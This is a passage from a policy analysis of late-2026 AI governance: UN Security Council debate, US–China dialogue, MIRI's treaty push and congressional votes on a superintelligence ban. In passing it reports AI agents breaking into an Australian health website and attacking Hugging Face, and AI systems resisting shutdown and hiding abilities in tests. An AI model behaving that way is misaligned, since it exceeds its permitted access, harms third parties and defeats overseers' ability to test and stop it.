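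This new vocabulary makes official American statements easy to misread. When Trump promised to encourage superintelligence, he was praising an industry that makes chatbots and coding tools. He did not say whether anyone should build AI that exceeds people at most tasks, but he did not exclude such AI from his encouragement either. The vocabulary also works against MIRI, because a treaty to ban superintelligence now sounds, in the president's terms, like a treaty to ban all AI.

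Trump's boast about the American lead weakens part of his own case, because with a large lead the United States could delay somewhat without China overtaking it. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes a more cautious estimate from Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, who thought America was ahead but China was close enough to believe it could catch up. If he is right, it is reasonable to fear slowing down alone.

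### Altman and Amodei at the Security Council

On 23 September, the day after Trump's speech, France used its presidency of the Security Council to hold a meeting on AI. The Council had discussed AI before, but this was its first meeting specifically on the safety of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Speakers from 128 countries and other delegations mentioned AI in the General Assembly that month. Four years earlier, five had. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health website.

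The Council heard four invited speakers, none of them from MIRI: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, and Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI researcher who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI.

Amodei said that AI, if managed poorly, "could be a risk to humanity as a whole". dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) describes his three proposals. He said countries should start with narrow agreements that everyone could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They should also build ways of evaluating AI that keep up with its progress, and adopt common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control. He promised that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each release safe.

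All three proposals would let companies keep building. A ban on making biological weapons with AI restricts how people use a model, whatever its abilities. Common tests could do more if governments agreed to prohibit releasing or further training any model that failed them, but Amodei does not ask for that in the published accounts of the speech. His promise to slow down covers one company, and he conceded that the problem was bigger than any one company.

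Altman was equally blunt about the danger but vaguer about the remedy. "We could lose control of the future to AI," he told the Council (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). He argued that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, and that rival countries had sometimes cooperated when a powerful new technology appeared. The reports of his speech don't mention any specific rule or agreement that he wanted the Council to adopt.

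Bengio went further than either executive. He asked for licensing of frontier AI and told members not to accept the companies' claim that they were trapped in a race, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. "The race is not a law of nature," he said, as reported in Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. He called it the product of choices, including the companies' own. Bourgon asked the Senate for a similar licensing system in 2023, and the Sanders–Casar bill would create a similar one after its pause. Licensing lets governments refuse permission, but the work can continue if they grant it.

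Delangue disagreed with the others' tone, though OpenAI's agents had attacked his company, Hugging Face. He wanted stronger standards for disclosing incidents, but said "fear-based narratives" were a bad way to make decisions. He thought the greatest risk was unequal access to powerful AI, between attackers and defenders and between a few countries and everyone else. He told the Council that Hugging Face had defended itself with a Chinese model because it was less restricted than American ones.

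His argument is a serious objection to MIRI's draft. An agreement that gives Washington and Beijing the vetoes and requires other countries to get permission to own a large cluster of chips would concentrate power in the way he fears. MIRI could answer that defenders would keep today's models and that unequal access matters less than survival, but that would persuade only someone who already accepts MIRI's estimate of the danger.

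### How member states replied

Xinhua's reporters 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, summarised the speeches of several governments, and the British government published its own text in the FCDO's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The main positions were these:

| Country | What its representative wanted | Limit on how capable AI may become? |
|---|---|---|
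| France | New capabilities only as fast as people can understand, evaluate and control them; shared rules and a global governance mechanism under the UN | No fixed limit, though the principle implies slowing down when safety lags |
| United Kingdom | Rigorous testing, openness from companies and stronger defences; one set of global standards | No |
| United States | Countries sharing good practice; no global regulator | No, and no pause |
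| China | Better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation; more open-source AI | No |
| Russia | Human control under rules that each state sets for itself; talks between governments by consensus | No |

Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, came closest to MIRI's argument when he said that the pace at which companies develop AI must match people's ability to manage its risks. MIRI thinks that ability is already far behind, so in its view a government that applied this principle strictly would stop frontier development now. Barrot instead compared AI with the atom and wanted countries to regulate it "in order to make the most of its potential and avoid the worst", according to Financial Express' *AI leaders warn UN over 'killer robots'*.

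Kratsios rejected the appeals on behalf of the United States. According to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*, he accepted that the technology was advancing quickly, but said this was "not a reason to pause its further development" or to place it under new global structures. He added that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance".

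Kratsios also gave a reason that goes beyond competition with China. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he said, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, so the UN should help countries build their own expertise. He has a point, since inspectors and regulators with little technical knowledge can write rules that do harm and miss the danger. MIRI agrees that people don't understand the technology, but concludes that nobody should build it until they do. Kratsios's argument supports delaying regulation only if companies can safely continue in the meantime, which was the point in dispute.

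Fu Cong, China's ambassador, attacked "certain major Powers" for trying to keep their technological lead through monopoly, and said AI must not become a game for rich countries. He wanted development and security to have equal weight. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said governments could not ignore the companies' warnings "because they are right", and promised to seek common standards when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. RMF24 noted that the meeting ended without an international agreement or a common limit on the pace of development.

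The Council returned to the subject in November and mainly discussed weapons. According to Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026), Pakistan's envoy asked for measures to prevent an arms race and wanted decisions on nuclear weapons to stay under human control. A treaty on those issues could pass without restricting commercial training runs.

### The Super Intelligence Dialogue

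The United States and China announced a more concrete step on 25 and 26 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington. The White House said the two countries would hold a "U.S.–China Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of the technology, with the next exchange by November, and set up a channel to calm serious incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the announcement, noted that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose.

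China's foreign ministry described the same two things, but called the dialogue a dialogue on AI. The White House claimed that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". The dialogue's title is therefore weak evidence that Beijing meant to discuss ASI, and hardly better evidence that Washington did.

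Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who in April had attacked Sanders for inviting Chinese scientists to discuss AI rules, handled much of the preparation with Chinese officials. In a speech in New York on 10 November, he said the two countries wanted to guard against shared risks and avoid misunderstandings, and expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes that passage. Bessent also told his audience to have no illusions about the differences between the two countries, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026).

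Specialists interviewed by VOA expected the channel to matter more than the talks. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely reason to use it was an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said both leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems. None of them expected negotiations on comprehensive rules, and McGuire thought September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

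Triolo also pointed out that neither government can warn the other about an incident it doesn't know about. Both would therefore need laws requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and they would then have to agree on which incidents count as serious. The Trump administration prefers voluntary arrangements with companies, and unless that changes, Washington may be able to warn Beijing only about incidents that companies choose to disclose.

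MIRI's gradual route to a treaty includes secure channels between American and Chinese officials, so the incident channel would be progress by its standards. But the channel would deal with accidents after they happen, and MIRI expects that the first real loss of control over a superintelligence would be the last, which a hotline could do little about. Neither government's account of the dialogue includes the next steps on MIRI's route, which are notifying each other of large training runs and then limiting them.

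Nothing on record links the channel to MIRI either. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, both governments could see for themselves why they might need to explain such an event to each other.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence there, and Trump said they both had a strong interest in it. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that both sides promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough.

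Neither government appears to have announced a formal session of the dialogue by early December. If the presidents' conversation was meant to be the November exchange, it settled little. "Minimum guardrails" might eventually include a limit on superintelligence, or might mean shared advice on testing chatbots. Trump made the stricter reading unlikely the same day, when he said he opposed strong regulation intended to control and suppress "SI" and would not allow it, according to BigGo Finance.

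The two countries were also in a dispute over chips. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new curbs to strain relations. MIRI's draft depends on each country showing the other where its large chip clusters are and what they are used for. That would be hard to start while one country is trying to deny the other the chips, although a treaty limiting both might remove some of the reason for the restrictions.

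### MIRI's collection of Chinese statements

MIRI's memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), last updated on 13 October, collects evidence against the claim, often made by American opponents of a treaty, that China would never seriously take part in one. MIRI presents the memo's thirteen footnoted entries as showing that China has been willing to discuss global AI governance since at least 2017.

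The most important quotation is from Xi, who said at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and called for a global framework based on consensus. In the July version of its memo, MIRI introduced the quotation by writing that Xi had "warned that AI could escape human control". That went slightly beyond the words it quoted, and by October MIRI had removed the description, which made the memo more accurate. Xi raised human control again in a meeting with Trump in Shenzhen, so the passage MIRI quoted was probably not a one-off remark.

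Xi asked for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, but he did not ask anyone to stop developing AI. A government needs these measures if it expects companies to continue that work and wants to catch what goes wrong.

An older quotation sounds closer to MIRI's demand. In 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that AI must not turn into "a runaway wild horse" and that mankind needed "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". A Reuters report on the 2026 session, published in Arab News, mentions the same image from the 2023 meeting, so MIRI has the main point right. The "stop button" resembles MIRI's off-switch rather than the halt, because Zhang wanted people to be able to stop AI at critical moments and presumably continue with it at other times.

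MIRI's memo also quotes Zeng Yi and Xue Lan from Sanders's panel in April. Zeng said there was no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough, and Xue called international agreements "fragmented". Both remarks fit the published transcript. The memo leaves out Zeng's statement on the same panel that "we should stop superintelligence", which is much closer to MIRI's position than what it quotes from him there.

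Zeng supports a halt more strongly than anyone else in the memo. He signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments and the one-sentence statement on extinction, but he does not speak for the Chinese government. The official statement that is frankest about the technical danger comes from TC260, a Chinese standards body. It wrote in September 2026 that AI was showing signs of improving itself and that whether this would outrun human control "demands attention and vigilance". It also discussed reports of AI systems resisting shutdown and hiding their abilities in tests.

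None of the official statements in the memo supports a halt to frontier development or a treaty against superintelligence. Most call for a framework, under the UN or by consensus, without specifying its contents. China risks little by calling for such a framework while the United States refuses one, and it wins goodwill from countries that resent American dominance. MIRI also chose favourable material. Its October update came three weeks after Fu Cong promoted open-source AI and wider access to the technology in a speech to the Security Council, but the memo does not mention the speech.

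The memo does answer one claim well, made by Thomas Mahnken, who told Congress in June 2025 that he suspected nobody in China was having a similar conversation about risk. China's president, its standards officials and several of its leading scientists have since discussed loss of control in public. Their statements suggest that American officials could raise the subject without having to explain it first, which is roughly what happened in September. The statements do not show that Beijing would accept inspectors, or keep its promises if it did. No published account of the talks shows that officials on either side used MIRI's memo.

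### No government backs a ban

By early December 2026 no government appears to have endorsed a treaty that would ban superintelligence. Britain had declined to back Alex Sobel's bill, and Canada had signed a voluntary declaration. France spoke of matching the pace of development to safety, and China spoke of consensus and human control. The United States rejected both a pause and a global regulator. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, named runaway AI as one of three existential threats shortly before the General Assembly met, but he has no power to negotiate for member states.

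Trump and Xi had another chance to say what they meant by guardrails at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

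## Congress after the midterm elections, November and December 2026

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026 (Gioino, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, Fortune, 2026). From January the party will decide which bills get a vote and which company heads must testify. A ban on superintelligence therefore has a better chance of a serious debate than it had in September. But President Trump opposes binding limits on AI and can veto any bill, and Democrats are well short of the votes to override him.

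Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, a careers charity concerned with AI risk, credits the Democrats with at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, presumably counting independents such as Bernie Sanders who sit with the party. The gains include Senate seats in Mississippi, South Carolina and Kansas, and the new senators from those states may be wary of a bill with Sanders's name on it.

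### AI as an election issue

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* headlined its post-election issue "US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation". Wiblin is more cautious and thinks AI was not among the three largest issues, but was perhaps the fourth or fifth reason voters turned on the governing party.

The most direct votes on AI were local ones about data centres. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, reports that voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting them. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, gives a lower count of about 33 out of roughly 45. Landes adds that voters were mostly worried about electricity bills, noise and strained infrastructure. The results therefore don't necessarily reflect voters' views on superintelligence.

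Giella cites a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. According to Wiblin, four in five Americans, including almost 80 percent of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development. These polls show strong support for regulation, but they are weaker evidence of support for the global halt MIRI wants, because people can want rules that slow AI companies down without wanting the companies to stop.

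### Ansari's call

Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, had joined Greg Casar in introducing the House version of the superintelligence ban. After the election she wrote on X, according to The Standard, that the "top of the Democratic agenda on day 1" should be a pause on advanced AI development, regulation of an "out of control industry" and a ban on superintelligence.

Landes objected to treating Ansari's list as a single demand. The pause would be temporary, the regulation would require a new federal department, and the ban would last until Congress repealed it. A Democrat could easily support a regulator and oppose the ban, so Ansari's party could claim to have acted on her list while leaving out the part closest to MIRI's concern. Her post did not mention China or an international agreement.

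The bill has not moved since September, according to Gioino, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January. They may find a new ally in Michigan's senator-elect, Abdul El-Sayed, who has backed similar proposals, according to *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency on Senate floor* (Curi, 2026).

### Sanders's speech of 2 December

In a Senate floor speech on 2 December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and asked Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. No vote followed, and he said he would reintroduce his bill in January. Calling AI an emergency had no legal effect, because only the president can declare one under the National Emergencies Act.

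Sanders spoke about jobs, privacy, children and democracy, as he had in April, but he gave extinction more weight. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026), he said there was a "real possibility" that AI smarter than people could escape human control and threaten humanity's existence. He compared AI companies to a restaurant whose customers fall ill, which the health department would shut down. The comparison makes a good case for regulating the companies, but health inspectors usually act after people have fallen ill. MIRI argues for a halt on the grounds that nobody would be left to act after a disaster caused by superintelligence.

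Sanders supported his case with other people's warnings about AI. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* reports that he quoted Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI leads to human extinction within a few decades. Curi lists warnings in his prepared remarks from Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Dario Amodei, Elon Musk, Paul Christiano (an OpenAI Foundation board member) and Alexandr Wang (now Meta's chief AI officer), but none from anyone at MIRI. Wang is a surprising choice because he co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which rejected a voluntary moratorium in 2025. A few weeks before the speech, he wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improves itself without constraint.

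These estimates allowed Sanders to argue from caution. He conceded that the experts' fears might be misplaced and said, "I would rather be safe than sorry." Yudkowsky and Soares argue that extinction is the likely result of building superintelligence, so almost any sacrifice to prevent it is justified. Someone who accepts only Sanders's argument has to weigh the drawbacks of prevention, including lost medical advances and the chance that China continues development. That person might reasonably support a pause but reject a treaty that allows military strikes on data centres.

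### What he said about other countries

In his speech, Sanders mentioned other countries mostly as places where AI had already done harm. He quoted Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, as saying that Britain had suffered more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He also cited Australia's disclosure in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into its health system, and he called the break-in the first known case of a rogue AI breaching a sovereign government.

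The two examples are different problems. An AI-assisted attack usually has a person behind it, and better defences or policing may be enough to deal with it. The Australian break-in is closer to loss of control, though the system the agent entered was a government health website. Sanders also pointed to recent outages in banking, air travel, email and a National Security Agency communications system. According to Giella, the administration said these were not major coordinated cyberattacks. The outages are therefore weak support for Sanders's case until investigators establish their cause.

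Sanders had called for a treaty in mid-September, but the detailed accounts of his December speech in Common Dreams and Hindustan Times do not report a new appeal. Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty* (2026) reports that in September he again cited Reagan and Gorbachev's arms agreement and said that Trump and Xi "must do the same" to keep AI under human control. That is closer to MIRI's plan than his reported remarks in December, since it starts with the same two governments. But he did not propose a halt in that passage, and an agreement on shared safety standards would also fit his description. The bill he plans to reintroduce would make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

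TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* raised the usual objection about foreign competitors. It also described how Sanders differs from the AI companies, several of whose leaders say they want rules. OpenAI has proposed raising the limits on AI's abilities gradually as safety techniques improve, while Sanders wants one permanent limit.

Common Dreams reported that the speech came after Amodei announced that Anthropic was halting development of its most advanced models, but TechRadar wrote only that AI developers were publicly contemplating slowing down. If Anthropic has stopped, it has gone further than its September call to slow the industry, but it could resume at any time.

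### Counting the votes

A simple majority can pass a bill in the House. In the Senate, opponents can usually filibuster a bill, blocking it by prolonging debate, unless 60 senators vote to end the debate. If the president vetoes the bill, it becomes law only if two thirds of those voting in each chamber pass it again.

| Step | Votes needed if everyone votes | Expected Democrats | Republicans needed if every Democrat agrees |
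|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 250 | 0 |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 250 | 40 |
| Senate consent to a treaty | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 votes in the Senate. He does not think it could survive a veto at today's level of concern unless its sponsors weakened it until it was not much use.

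The last column probably overstates Democratic support. Neither Mark Warner nor Ro Khanna would support even Sanders's data centre moratorium. Landes doubts that the party will unite behind a bill with 20-year prison sentences. If five Democratic senators refused, the sponsors would need nine Republicans to end a filibuster and sixteen to override a veto.

Overriding a veto takes as many senators as consenting to a treaty, but a treaty also needs a president willing to negotiate it. Congress could therefore impose a ban within the United States against Trump's wishes, but it could not make him reach an agreement with China. MIRI thinks an American pause without China would achieve little.

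Even if Congress overrode his veto, Trump would staff the new AI department and so could influence how soon the Sanders–Casar pause ended. A Democratic Senate could reject his nominees, which might prolong the pause. Supporters of a halt may like that possibility, but it gives Republicans who want only a temporary pause a good reason to vote no.

### Republicans who want binding rules

Wiblin names Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn as Republican senators who have led the push to act on AI, and guesses that many others quietly sympathise. Even if all three sat in the new Senate and voted with every Democrat, that would make 59 votes, one short of the number needed to end a filibuster.

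Their interest in AI does not mean they support a ban. Hawley's main proposal is the AI Risk Evaluation Act, which he introduced with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal in 2025. It would have the Department of Energy test advanced systems for dangers such as loss of control, and companies could not release a system without taking part. Unlike the White House's arrangement with the companies, the bill would be binding. But it restricts only release, which MIRI considers too late, and a company could still train a more powerful model. John Moolenaar's Chip Security Act would also bind companies, though he wants to track chips to keep America ahead of China.

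Vice President J.D. Vance sounded tougher in September. According to Miotti in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he told AI companies that "if you're building Frankenstein, stop". But he let the companies decide whether they were.

Some conservative campaigners are trying to move the Republican Party further. Brendan Steinhauser, whose Alliance for Secure AI had called the Sanders–Casar bill too strong, works with his wife Randan to recruit Republicans, parents and faith leaders. He told Shapira in *Can Republicans STOP AI Doom?* that Trump's own voters support safeguards. Randan Steinhauser said they often hear Republicans argue, "if we don't do it, China's gonna do it". A treaty that bound China would answer this objection, but Republicans would have to accept inspections and shared control, which the administration rejects.

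The podcast's host, Liron Shapira, doubted that small laws and protests against data centres would lead to action quickly enough. The Steinhausers replied that these laws and protests build the coalition needed to regulate superintelligence later. MIRI has worried since 2024 that ordinary bargaining would leave a law too weak to matter. The Steinhausers have the better account of how Congress usually works, but their method needs several years, and MIRI does not think anyone can count on having that long.

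### Measures that could pass sooner

Narrower AI bills have wider support than a ban. Several lawmakers have introduced bills, including the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the House, that would require emergency shutdown mechanisms, or "kill switches", for advanced systems. Wiblin thinks this requirement, protection for whistleblowers at AI companies, and a duty to report serious incidents to Congress might each win two thirds of both chambers. He is more confident about measures against China, such as stricter export controls and action against chip smuggling.

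A reporting duty would also support the incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September, if the reports quickly reached the executive branch as well as Congress.

Security requirements could also slow the companies down. Wiblin says China may well be stealing the weights of American models, the numbers that determine how a model behaves and are needed to run it. He suggests Congress require companies to secure their weights before they train more powerful models. A Republican who thinks a pause would let China win could vote for that, since theft also helps China. But the requirement would stop training only until a company improved its security, and it would not prevent a company with good security from building superintelligence.

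Wiblin argues that stricter export controls would strengthen America's position if it ever wanted to negotiate a treaty. But they might equally persuade Beijing that any American proposal to limit computing power was another attempt to hold China back. China was already objecting to new chip restrictions in November.

Congress can also attach measures to bills that a president would find hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill. Wiblin would use such a bill to fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. A larger testing agency could help enforce almost any later AI law, but testing alone would not stop companies from improving their models.

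### Committees and hearings

Sanders is set to chair the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions in January, which will let him call hearings but not advance his bill, because it went to the Commerce Committee. The House version went to the Oversight Committee. Its presumptive chairman, Robert Garcia, said "Lawyer up" on election night, a warning that he plans to investigate the Trump family's businesses. Those investigations will compete with AI for the committee's time.

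Jim Himes, a Connecticut Democrat, is due to lead the House Intelligence Committee. He complained at the end of November that Republicans had shut the committee out of closed-door interviews with Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and promised to pursue the issues the following year. His committee would be a natural place to ask whether American agencies could detect a secret Chinese training run. MIRI's supporters and critics need a good answer to that question to settle their argument about verification.

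Wiblin wants Congress to question AI company staff under oath about which models their companies are training, how much computing power they are using, and whether they have withheld embarrassing safety results. Bourgon had given Canadian MPs similar advice. Officials would also need the computing figures to enforce any compute threshold, whether MIRI's or the one in the Sanders–Casar bill.

### MIRI in the autumn

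MIRI's autumn newsletter, *Meeting the moment*, opened with "The global conversation on AI has begun." It cited Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, the calls from chief executives and more than a thousand employees for a possible slowdown, and the rogue AI incidents. Aaron Scher also wrote a policy statement that Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed on the institute's behalf. It begins by saying that MIRI has warned of extinction for more than two decades and that the policy world has learned of the danger only recently. The second claim is broadly fair, though Brad Sherman was giving speeches about the danger in 2007 and Bourgon made the case to four senators in 2023.

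MIRI's staff repeated its central demand in interviews. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings*, Soares told Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of *The Atlantic*, that he put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 50 percent. He wanted governments to halt the training of general-purpose AI and researchers to work instead on specialised systems, such as ones for cancer research and safer self-driving cars. This goes beyond the Sanders–Casar bill, whose pause is temporary and covers only the largest models.

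Scher made a more moderate case on a programme from TVW, a public affairs channel in Washington State. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) reports that he cited a survey by AI Impacts, a research group, in which the median AI researcher gave "something like a 10% chance" that the technology kills everyone. The survey's medians were 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question, and both are far below Soares's estimate. TVW contrasted Scher's view with that of Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who thinks the greater danger is that a few organisations will control AI and, through it, the information people receive.

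In November MIRI also began an advertising campaign with the agency Don't Panic, including a video for cinemas and outdoor advertisements in New York. Bourgon said that the public "never agreed to the risks" of superintelligence and that the campaign would help people say no. The campaign follows MIRI's earlier plan to reach officials partly through the voters they want to please.

On the forum LessWrong, rcc (2026) doubted in *rcc's Shortform* that the advertisement would work, because it did not define superintelligence and appealed to viewers' fear of extinction without explaining how AI could cause it. Viewers might also confuse the term with Trump's new name for all AI. Another reader thought the advertisement was fine because many people already distrust AI companies and know the idea. The polls partly support that reader. But a voter who takes "superintelligence" to mean chatbots might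 ask a representative for something very different from a treaty, and the representative would have little reason to correct the mistake.
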